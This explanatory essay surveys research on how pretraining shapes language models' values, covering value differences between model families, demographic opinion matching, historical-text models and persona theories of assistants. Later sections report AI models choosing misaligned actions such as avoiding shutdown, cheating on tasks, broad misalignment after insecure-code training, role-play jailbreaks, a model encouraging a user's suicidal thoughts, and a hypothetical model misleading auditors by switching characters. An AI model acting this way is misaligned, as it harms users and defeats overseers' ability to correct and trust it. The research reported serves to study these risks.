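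The two families still have a lot in common. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models.

Model size could have contributed to the difference, because three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion. But Christian and colleagues found the same split in the word probabilities of two small models of similar size, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The split was already present in the pretrained versions, which is good evidence that it begins in pretraining. The study compared models with one another and not with people, so it doesn't show which family is closer to human values.

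### The reward implied by two models

The dictionaries could only reveal differences in the values they cover. To search the whole vocabulary, the researchers treated the difference between two models as a reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with a model π₁ and a reward r, and penalises the model for moving too far from where it started. The ideal result is

π₂(y | x) = π₁(y | x) exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

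Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, β sets how strongly the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

β r(x, y) = log [π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)] + constant

The calculation works for almost any two models, even if neither came from the other. With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, it gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Unlike the endogenous reward, this implicit reward depends on how much more likely an answer is under one model than under the other.

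The raw ratio gives too much weight to tokens that neither model would ever produce. Suppose "Freedom" has a probability of 5% in Gemma and 60% in Llama, while a junk token has one in a trillion and one in a hundred million. The log-ratios are 2.5 and 9.2, so the junk token wins. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½ (π₁ + π₂) × log (π₂ / π₁)

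"Freedom" now scores 0.81, and the junk token scores almost zero. As a check, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience", and those ten words got the highest weighted scores.

They then compared the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. Of the 85,517 tokens the models share, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion), and the gap generally widened with model size.

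The widening suggests that larger models don't converge on one set of values, but it comes from instruction-tuned models and a single prompt. The score also grows when a model becomes more confident. If Gemma's probability for "Freedom" fell from 5% to 0.1% while Llama's stayed at 60%, the score would rise from 0.81 to 1.92, although Gemma was unlikely to answer "Freedom" in either case.

A study of more ordinary choices also found little agreement between models. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely various travellers were to choose each of 300 US airports as a destination. Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters rarely agreed on the five most likely destinations, and changing the model's size altered the answers more than changing the description of the traveller or the trip. The test measured agreement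 between models, not accuracy, so one size may have been much closer to real travellers' choices than another.

### How much feedback removes the difference?

Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of the two small models, using the same data and settings for both. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed at first but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. Across runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, roughly 100,000 pairs were needed to overcome the difference, about 14 times the size of the HelpSteer2 dataset.

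Even 100,000 pairs didn't always remove the differences between reward models. One built on Qwen2.5-3B leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from both of the others after training on 106,000 pairs. Another group's reward models still differed after more than 630,000 pairs, but that group's method is designed to preserve some of the starting model's abilities and may preserve its values too.

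These results support the idea that pretraining teaches values, since the values persist after a good deal of explicit feedback. But they count against the idea that pretraining teaches every model the same values.

### Which Americans?

Opinion polls allow a comparison with actual people. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center and compared the probabilities of the options with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The models are now obsolete, but later studies have built on the method. For a question with N ordered options, the score is

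similarity = 1 − W / (N − 1)

W is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps probability has to move along the scale to turn one set of answers into the other. Suppose everyone answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always picks the next option, "a fair amount", scores 0.67, and one that always picks the last option, "not at all", scores 0.

The table shows two base versions of GPT-3, the small ada and the much larger davinci, as well as text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained further with human feedback.

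| Group | ada | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base models were closest to moderates and people on low incomes, while the feedback-trained model was closest to liberals and people on high incomes. Santurkar and colleagues note that this second profile resembles that of the mostly young, college-educated contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT, but the data behind OpenAI's commercial models isn't public. None of the models represented people over 65 or widowed people well.

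The model trained with feedback matched liberals less well than davinci did, though. It was closest to liberals only because its match with other groups fell further. It usually put more than 99% of its probability on one option, while real groups are divided in their answers.

The smaller base model, ada, scored higher than the larger one for every group in the table. Ada may have scored well partly because it spread its probability evenly across the answers, and an even spread is never very far from the responses of a divided public.

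### Does size help with a named group?

Newer studies cover more models and more countries. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets covering participants from over 130 countries and asked 45 models to predict the distribution of people's answers. A model scores 0 if it does no better than assuming every option is equally popular, and 100 if it predicts the distribution perfectly. For example, if people split 70–30, a prediction of 60–40 scores about 50 because it is halfway between 50–50 and the actual split.

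Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, for both base and instruction-tuned models. The gains for base models were small. Qwen2.5 went from 12.3 at 32 billion parameters to 13.3 at 72 billion, and OLMo 2 from 13.8 at 13 billion to 15.9 at 32 billion. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Five of the strongest models did worse when they predicted a particular group's answers instead of the whole population's. The largest drop, 9.9 points, was for groups defined by how religious they were. Hu and colleagues picked questions on which groups differ most, so the drop would be smaller on typical questions.

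In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 models with 4 to 70 billion parameters rate how offensive, polite or intimate a text was, with and without a description of the rater, such as "you are White". Among instruction-tuned models, size correlated strongly with how well the ratings matched people's (r = 0.85). But across all 23 models, size had almost no correlation with how much the description improved the match (r = 0.016), so larger models were no better at adjusting their ratings to the group described.

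Descriptions helped 10 of the 11 base models, and on average they helped for every group. Some of the improvement came from a general correction, because base models rated comments as more offensive than people did and most descriptions lowered those ratings. The descriptions also produced about the right difference between groups on offensiveness. Black raters' scores were 0.070 higher than White raters' on a scale from 0 to 1, and the descriptions produced a difference of 0.075. On politeness, however, they produced a difference in the wrong direction.

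*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes describing a group's opinions from answering as one of its members. It uses 59 Pew questions about the economy, asked about the public as a whole and six groups, including Republicans and Protestants. The table gives the average error as a Wasserstein distance, so lower is better. Treating every option as equally popular gives an error of 0.58.

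| Model | Describing opinions, base / post-trained | Answering as a member, base / post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.61 / 0.60 | 0.42 / 0.57 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.46 / 0.70 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.46 / 0.35 | 0.44 / 0.64 |

The larger Olmo base model was much better at describing opinions but slightly worse at answering as a member of a group. Two sizes from one family are weak evidence, but they fit the result from Occhipinti and colleagues. So far, larger models clearly know more about people's answers, including those of named groups when the question is direct, but they aren't clearly better at taking on a particular group's taste. Greater scale won't help when the prompt doesn't identify the taste, as with the invented preference for poems about the sun.

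### Countries and languages

Models also encode some differences between countries. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared how similarly models represent 43 countries with how similarly people in those countries answered the World Values Survey. The correlation was 0.34 for a Llama model, 0.28 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen. Geographic distance alone gave 0.25, so only Qwen did much better than distance.

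A model's default values can also change with the language of the conversation. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that models lean towards secular values and self-expression. It finds that this lean is weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and that some models shift towards tradition and security in Hindi. The paper argues that models have learned about other values but don't express them by default. In its experiments, prompting one model for deliberately varied answers covered people's values better than sampling separately from 21 models.

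### Does preference training narrow the range?

If pretraining teaches a skewed set of preferences, human feedback may not correct it, and can remove variety that the base model had.

The formula for π₂ shows how. Suppose a base model gives two answers 60% and 40% of the time, and 60% of raters prefer the first. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first answer's reward is higher by only ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With β set to 10, training multiplies the odds of the first answer by exp(10 ln 1.5), or about 58. The model then gives the second answer only about 1% of the time, although 40% of raters prefer it.

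Hu and colleagues' results fit this account. Across 13 pairs of models, instruction-tuned versions did better than base versions on questions where people mostly agree, by up to 40 points, and worse where people were most divided. Hu and colleagues estimate that instruction tuning directly raised scores by 6.5 points, probably because the models followed the task better, and lowered them by 1.7 points by making answers less varied. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the researchers read base models' predictions from token probabilities but asked the tuned models to state theirs.

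In Grief-Albert and colleagues' test, base models understated the differences between groups by about 30%, while post-trained models roughly doubled them. Occhipinti and colleagues found a similar exaggeration in offensiveness ratings. Telling an instruction-tuned model that it was Black raised its ratings by 0.080, but Black raters' ratings were only 0.052 above the average. These models' answers were further from Black raters' answers with the description than without it.

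Preference training is only one cause. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* asked models to produce answers in set proportions, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. OLMo 2's average error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after instruction tuning, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Further pretraining on code didn't increase the error in Qwen2.5. GPT-4o gave answer A in all 200 attempts but described the 70–30 split correctly when asked, so it hadn't lost the information.

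The narrowing doesn't seem inevitable. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) introduces a post-training method that teaches models to match a range of answers, and reports that the resulting models match the distribution of human answers better than the pretrained models they started from.

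## Does pretraining data already contain feedback?

Studies of pretraining often compare a base model with its post-trained version and attribute the difference to instructions and feedback. This comparison works only if the base model was trained on neither. Many recent base models were trained on some of both, because their pretraining data contains human judgements and the output of models that learned from such judgements.

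### Votes and quality filters

Votes helped to select pretraining text years before ChatGPT. For GPT-2, in 2019, OpenAI built WebText, a collection of about 8 million documents, from web pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least 3. For GPT-3, it used a classifier to select more pages that resembled WebText and other curated sources, so Reddit votes influenced the choice even of pages that nobody had posted there. GPT-2 was not trained on the votes themselves, unlike the reward models that learned from Stack Exchange scores. People also vote for links because they are funny or surprising, so this selection has little to do with what makes a reply helpful.

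Newer filters select more directly for good answers. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish high-quality text from a sample of ordinary web pages. Their high-quality examples included OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions with responses mostly from GPT-4, and ELI5, a set of answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. They added UltraChat and WildChat, two collections of ChatGPT conversations.

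The classifier scored every web page, and web pages made up 76% of the main pretraining mix. Within each topic, the researchers included up to seven copies of the highest-scoring pages and dropped the lowest-scoring ones. In their example, they drop the bottom 40% of pages and include the top 5% seven times. Suppose the other 55% appear once, and that 2% of all pages answer a reader's question directly and score in the top 5%. Those pages would then grow from 2% of the text to almost 16% (0.02 × 7 / 0.90).

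The model still learns only by predicting text that is mostly human. But ChatGPT's style came partly from human ratings, so a filter that favours pages resembling ChatGPT's replies also selects for some of what the raters liked. It probably selects for tone and layout more than accuracy, since this type of classifier relies on words and short phrases and can't check whether an answer is right.

### Instructions before post-training

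Ettinger and colleagues kept example requests and conversations out of the first stage of pretraining, partly because such data has an outsized effect on benchmark scores. They added this data in midtraining, where 28% of the 100-billion-token mix consisted of instructions with responses (6.1 billion tokens), worked reasoning (8.3 billion) and questions with answers (13.9 billion).

Post-trained models produced much of this material. GPT-4o mini turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote questions about Wikipedia passages, and Google's Gemini wrote some of the reasoning. In part of the instruction data, the researchers separated messages with blank lines instead of the special markers that chat models use, so the conversations looked like any other text.

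Olmo 3 isn't unusual. The midtraining data for its predecessor, OLMo 2, included 17 billion tokens from the FLAN instruction collection, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). The OLMo 2 base model had therefore probably seen many instructions before instruction tuning made it worse at giving answers in set proportions, so comparing the model before and after tuning may have understated the effect of instructions. Qwen2.5's developers used instruction-tuned Qwen2 models to filter and balance its pretraining data and to write some of it, as *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) points out. This may help explain why even a small Qwen2.5 base model answered every bare maths question, while the far larger DeepSeek-V3-Base often didn't.

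*Instruction Pre-Training* (Cheng, Gu and colleagues, 2024) made the practice systematic. The researchers used a model to generate about 200 million request-response pairs from ordinary documents, then mixed the pairs into the pretraining text. They reported that this produced better base models, which also gained more from later instruction tuning.

Ettinger and colleagues measured what each data source contributed to Olmo 3 by training on 5 billion tokens from that source mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, then comparing the result with training on web text alone. The questions made from Reddit threads added 3 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but benchmarks like this don't measure whether people like a model's answers. The experiment that replaced "okay" with "chicken" in Olmo's midtraining data is better evidence about behaviour, because changing that one word changed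 which opening led the model to reason well.

Even so, a base model with instruction data in its pretraining can behave very differently from an assistant. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations* tested how often misleading cues made OLMo 2 7B abandon answers it knew. The rate was 5.3% for the base model and 57.7% after instruction tuning, so the FLAN data used in midtraining hadn't produced this weakness.

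### Chatbots on the web

Chatbot replies can also enter a web crawl without the developer choosing to include them. Olmo 3's crawl ran to the end of 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT, and by then people had posted many of ChatGPT's replies online. A base model trained on those pages might answer a bare request because it predicts a chatbot transcript. It would then seem to have become helpful through pretraining alone, even though it had learned the pattern from a post-trained model's replies.

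The size of this effect is hard to measure because web pages rarely identify which sentences a model wrote. GPT-3 and the models that Askell and colleagues tested in 2021 avoid this problem because they were trained before ChatGPT was released, and they showed little sign of answering by default. When a newer base model does better, either its size or the chatbot text in its training data could explain the improvement.

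### A model from 1930

A cleaner test needs text written before chatbots, forum votes and the web. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. They also trained a twin with the same architecture and compute on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages.

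Text from before 1931 contains plenty of approval and complaint, for example in book reviews and advice on manners, and publishers and editors selected much of it. But it contains no judgements of a chatbot's answers, so it is close to the data without explicit feedback that the hypothesis requires.

Talkie did worse than its twin on standard benchmarks. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and numeracy. Poor scans may explain some of the remaining difference. In separate experiments, a model trained on machine transcriptions of old texts learned 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

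To turn talkie into an assistant, Levine and colleagues first trained it on requests and responses extracted from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books. They then used preference training, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging talkie's answers to newly written requests. On requests kept out of training, Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on selected conversations it had with Claude Opus 4.6.

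Talkie had already learned from the period manuals when it received its starting score of 2.0, so pretraining on old text and imitating old books had left a model of this size well short of what Claude considered a good assistant. Feedback closed part of the gap, but Claude was the judge in both training and the test, so some of the improvement may be a better fit to Claude's preferences. An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters came out of this training "speaking in listicles", a habit it is unlikely to have learned from the period manuals. This supports the suggestion by Lin and colleagues that ChatGPT learned to write in lists from feedback.

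Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Introducing talkie*, notes that modern models helped train the chat version, so it isn't free of modern influence. Willison asked it to generate an SVG, a type of image file, of a pelican riding a bicycle. Talkie replied that such an image had been generated in 1860 and described the bird's posture on the saddle. It had learned to respond like a reference book, but it didn't produce the image or admit that it didn't understand the request.

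Some modern text also got past the filter. The 13-billion-parameter model contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Modern ideas about good manners or what makes a good explanation could have leaked in the same way. They would be harder to notice than facts with dates, but they matter more for this question.

The most useful comparison would give both twins the same post-training and ask people which is the better assistant. If people preferred the modern twin even on topics where both answered factual questions equally well, that would suggest that web text contains information about helpfulness that older text doesn't. Levine and colleagues published only benchmark comparisons, and in May 2026 the project's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, offered the modern twin only as a base model. Talkie is also small by current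 standards. In April 2026 its developers were training a GPT-3-level model, and they hoped eventually to replace Claude as the judge with their own historical models, which would test whether preferences learned from old text are enough to train an assistant.

### Answers in period vocabulary

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) went further in keeping modern answers out. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, for about two and a half passes over 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. For instruction tuning, they accepted a response only if its words, apart from a short list such as "the" and "this", came from a passage in a period source. Some example conversations came from parliamentary debates, with the assistant's replies taken word for word from the speeches.

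They made one version of the assistant with 1,030 examples and another with 287,860. On IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys explicit rules, the version with more examples did significantly worse than talkie on only one of four measures, although talkie is nearly twice as large and was trained with Claude's feedback. The version with 1,030 examples did worse on all four. So training on judgements of its own answers may have given talkie only a small advantage in obeying simple rules.

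Luo and colleagues also asked the models about historical events from before their cutoff dates. The table shows how often the models gave the correct year and details.

| Model | Base | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| talkie | 2.9% | 34.5% |
| TypewriterLM, 1,030 examples | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| TypewriterLM, 287,860 examples | 0.9% | 6.2% |

Talkie's score on events after 1930 stayed at 0% by the same standard, so post-training didn't simply add modern knowledge. Much of the increase probably came from facts the base model had learned but didn't give when asked, though the conversations with Claude may also have taught it some older history.

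Modern judgement also influenced TypewriterLM's training. Claude Opus wrote the requests for the smaller set, and an AI judge chose which responses were good enough to include. A version of TypewriterLM wrote the requests for the larger set, but an AI judge again discarded requests and responses that didn't fit together. Some later text also leaked into the training data. Luo and colleagues traced the model's knowledge of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a long-running publication that the archive had dated by its first volume. They warn that modern social values would be harder to detect than modern events.

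Later historical models include *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a classical Chinese model intended for research on historical language and knowledge cutoffs rather than on preferences.

### Marking good and bad text

If judgements can enter pretraining by accident, developers can also put them there on purpose. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared five ways of doing so. The most successful was conditional training. An automatic scorer rates each sentence of the training text, or each line of code, and the researchers insert a marker for "good" or "bad" in front of it. The model then learns to predict both the markers and the text by maximising

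log P(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …)

where x₁ is the first sentence and c₁ is its marker. When the researchers want the model to write something, they start it off with the "good" marker.

In the sourdough forum, the asker's thanks came after the reply, so they couldn't guide it. Conditional training puts the judgment of a text before the text itself, so it can influence what the model writes.

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. In one test, they used an automatic detector of toxic comments as the scorer. It gave the models' output an average toxicity probability of 1.41% after ordinary pretraining and 0.11% after conditional training. Discarding low-scoring documents also worked well, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method did. Conditional training largely preserved that ability on language tests, but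 not on writing code.

Models revealed less personal information when the markers appeared from the start of training. The researchers varied when the markers appeared while keeping the total amount of text the same. The score, where lower is better, was 0.0013 with markers throughout, 0.0018 with markers only in the second half and 0.0023 with markers only in the last tenth. The researchers also had InstructGPT write prompts intended to draw out personal information. The model with markers throughout took ten rounds of these attacks to do as badly as a model with later markers did after one. It was still not safe, because its results were still getting worse after the tenth round.

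A scorer judged every sentence for training, so these results don't show that models learn preferences without explicit feedback. They suggest that marking bad text during pretraining helps a small model. A larger model may already recognise toxic text well enough to need fewer markers, but Korbak and colleagues tested only one model size. Toxicity, personal data and untidy code are also much easier to score automatically than helpfulness.

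### What models learn from text about AI

Pretraining text also includes a lot of writing about AI, from science fiction to research on how AI systems might deceive people. A base model can draw on all of it when predicting what an AI assistant would do. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this writing by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI.

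They measured it with 4,174 questions that each put an AI in a difficult situation and offered two actions. One action was misaligned, meaning it served the AI's own ends against its developers' wishes, for example by avoiding shutdown. For each question based on articles, other AI models wrote thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations, but they wrote none for the questions based on textbooks. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

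| Text about AI in pretraining | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the most relevant to ordinary pretraining, since it involves no invented documents. A filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data as about AI or hostile non-human characters, and replacing those documents made the model choose misaligned actions less often. Evidently, what people had written about AI influenced the model's predictions of how an AI would behave. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance may account for part of the difference.

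The last row shows a larger effect, but the added documents amount to a form of instruction. The documents, written by post-trained models such as GPT-5 Mini, described an AI making the right choice and often explained why it had rejected the wrong one. The result on textbook questions shows that the model hadn't just memorised answers, but it may have learned a simple rule, such as choosing whichever option sounds more responsible. Such a rule is easy to apply when there are only two options.

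The effect persisted after instruction tuning and preference training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the post-trained model whose pretraining data included documents about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unaltered text. Adding 500 million tokens of these documents only in the last 1% of base training led to a rate of 15.2% after post-training, close to the 13.2% for a model trained on eleven times as many such tokens throughout base training. The documents lowered scores on general benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points.

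Text about AI can also change how a model generalises from later training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment at Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat on tasks began to misbehave in other ways. Documents that broke the association between cheating and bad behaviour prevented the other misbehaviour. Tice and colleagues found that their own documents didn't protect a model against a similar effect, in which training on narrowly harmful examples makes it misbehave more broadly.

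### How easily later training overrides it

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how firmly such lessons hold in larger models. They invented a game in which a model chooses which ship to send on a trading run, either by following a charter of rules or by picking the cheapest option. They trained base models on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on ordinary instructions, and finally on 8,192 example decisions in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice.

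When the charter and the lowest price later pointed to different ships, GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured the lowest price over the charter. The rate fell to 13%, even though the model had been trained on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter.

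The documents didn't influence a 4-billion-parameter model at any dose the researchers tried. They did influence models with 12, 27 and 110 billion parameters, but all three remained sensitive to a small number of conflicting examples. GLM also applied the charter unevenly. When the final training covered only five of its seven rules, the documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to only 53%. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced documents that showed dispatchers following those two rules with general descriptions.

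The game and its rules were fictional, so the model could learn them only from these documents. Preferences that run through trillions of tokens of ordinary text may be harder to remove, as the value differences between Llama and Gemma were. In ordinary conversation, the version of GLM that followed the charter 90% of the time and the version that followed it 13% of the time knew the charter's rules about equally well and endorsed them at similar rates, so asking them about their values would have missed the difference in behavior.

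## Does a model that knows what people want act on it?

Both versions of GLM had learned the charter, but only one usually followed it. The same gap between knowledge and behavior exists in base models, which can use what they have learned about people to help or exploit them.

A base model can use its knowledge of what a person wants to help or to exploit them, depending on the text it is continuing. Suppose a widow writes that she has $40,000 and wants to put it somewhere safe for her grandchildren. If the text looks like a newspaper's money column, the model can continue it as an honest adviser who asks about her debts and suggests a savings account. If it looks like evidence from a fraud trial, the same model can continue it as a swindler who guarantees her 15% a year and asks for the grandchildren's names. Both replies depend on knowing what she wants, so a larger model that understands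 her better can make the advice more useful and the fraud more convincing.

The probability of a reply is a sum over the characters c who might be writing it:

P(reply | text) = Σ_c P(c | text) × P(reply | c, text)

Knowledge of what people want mainly improves the second factor, the model's predictions of what each character would write, but whether the widow gets good advice depends mostly on the first factor.

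*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that the preferences of a finished assistant, Claude Sonnet 4.5, affected how it predicted a coin flip, while its base model's predictions were usually neutral. A user's message offered two tasks, said a coin flip would decide between them, and broke off just before the result. In one version, heads meant working out the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. Claude continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions, it gave much more probability to the outcome that led to its preferred task, while the base model usually gave each outcome about 50%.

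For a fair coin, 50% is the better forecast. The base model could presumably predict which task most people would object to, but pretraining didn't reward it for letting that affect its forecast of the coin flip. Post-training made the model's preferences influence even a passage the user was supposed to be writing.

### One character out of many

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, explain such results with the persona selection model. They propose that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional villains and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished product behaves. They don't claim the idea is original, and they credit Andreas among others.

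A strict version of the idea treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is:

P(c | examples) ∝ P(examples | c) × P(c)

This could explain emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models began to express a desire to harm people. Suppose a model starts with a 99% probability that the Assistant is honest and a 1% probability that it is malicious. Suppose also that, when nobody asks for insecure code, an honest programmer writes it 1% of the time and a malicious one 80% of the time. One unrequested example then raises the probability of malice to about 45%, and a second raises it to 98%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would supply it equally often, so the probability would stay at 1%. Experiments fit this pattern. Models trained on the same code did not become broadly misaligned when the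 training prompts requested insecure code.

Training a model on descriptions of an assistant can also change how the Assistant behaves. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it used German, although they had never trained it on an example of Pangolin doing so. Other evidence comes from mistakes. A Claude model that ran a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Post-training probably didn't reward that claim, but it would be natural for a human shopkeeper to make it.

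If this account is right, feedback only has to select a kind and competent character that the model can already imitate, as LIMA's thousand examples seem to have done.

### Finding the Assistant inside the model

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character in the activations of three post-trained models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. Each role had five prompts, and the model answered 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role. An AI judge removed responses that didn't fit the role. The researchers then averaged the activations for each role's remaining responses and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the roles differed most.

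The main direction arranged the roles very similarly in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Bards and ghosts were at one end, and reviewers and consultants were at the other, close to the models' ordinary replies. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant axis as the average activation for ordinary replies minus the average for the roles.

To find out whether the axis came from pretraining, the researchers took it from post-trained models and added it to the activations of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. The base models completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times at each strength. Pushing towards the Assistant end produced more characters who were therapists or consultants, and fewer with a spiritual or religious purpose. The characters also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. As side effects,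 Gemma's characters became less outgoing and less anxious, and Llama's became less creative and curious.

Base models evidently represent a helpful professional before any post-training. But the axis came from post-trained models, so the experiment doesn't show that a base model favours that character on its own. Lu and colleagues also found that the main directions in base Gemma were nearly identical to those in the post-trained version. However, they ran the base model on responses that the post-trained version had written, so some of the similarity may come from the texts. They didn't compare base models of different sizes from one family, so it's still unknown whether scale makes the helpful character easier to select.

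### How firmly does the character hold?

The same study shows that post-training only loosely determines which character a model plays. Lu and colleagues gave the models 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and an instruction to play someone likely to answer it. The models responded harmfully to 65% to 89% of these combinations, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when given only the question.

The models' characters also shifted without any such trick. In conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users, requests for help with code or writing kept the models near the Assistant end of the axis, while discussions of emotional problems or the model's own consciousness moved them away. In one case, Llama eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis. A finished assistant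 therefore still takes much of its character from the text it is given, as a base model does.

Distance from the Assistant only roughly predicts harmful answers. The correlation between the two was between 0.39 and 0.52, and playing a demon led to more harm than playing an angel, although both roles were about equally far from the Assistant.

The researchers also tried to stop the drift, by setting a floor τ for the model's position on the axis:

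h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activations and v is the axis, scaled to length 1. If the floor is 5 and the position h·v falls to 3, the formula adds 2 along the axis. If the position is above 5, nothing changes. This method reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their scores on four tests of ability. A reduction of that size from the original rates would still leave more than a quarter of the attempts successful.

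### What reinforcement learning may add

Post-training may do more than select among the characters a language model has already learned. Marks and colleagues point out that networks with random starting parameters have learned superhuman chess by reinforcement learning, without seeing any human games. Those networks pursue a goal skilfully with no characters to draw on, so enough reinforcement learning could presumably also give a language model goals that belong to none of its characters.

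They illustrate a mild form of this with two invented characters. Alice knows about events up to 2025, and Bob only up to 2020. A developer trains the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play Alice as a liar, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, neither character is dishonest but the user is still misled, and an audit that looked only for dishonest characters would miss this.

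The evidence is mixed on how far current models have gone in this direction. Without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued "Please write me a poem about cats" as if it were part of a code notebook file, much as GPT-3 had continued the moon landing prompt with more prompts. That counts against the idea that a hidden agent with its own aims is only pretending to be the Assistant. But a pure predictor wouldn't favour one side of a coin. Some internal features, including ones linked to refusals, also appear only after post-training. One study found that these made up less than 1% of features, but Marks and colleagues warn that current tools may find features from pretraining more easily than new ones.

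Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse existing characters because developers mostly reward what a helpful and knowledgeable person might do, and reusing a character is a simple way to produce that behaviour. The argument weakens as developers use more reinforcement learning and apply it to tasks unlike anything people do in text. Marks and colleagues say the account seemed to predict behaviour just as well during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this is only their impression. A better test would be to give copies of one base model increasing amounts of reinforcement learning and check whether directions such as the Assistant axis still predict their behaviour.

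### Human values as a natural concept

Training can point a model towards human values more easily if the model already has a concept of them. Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, argues that it probably will have one. A simulation of every molecule in a person's body would predict the person's behavior, but nobody could easily find the person's values in it. Neural networks can't track that much detail, so they rely on summaries that keep the information relevant to things far away. "Tree" is such a summary, because it leaves out the position of each leaf but keeps what helps to predict the rest of the forest. Networks trained only to predict often represent trees with a single neuron or direction. Wentworth calls such concepts natural abstractions and gives a 70% chance that networks will represent human values in a similarly simple way.

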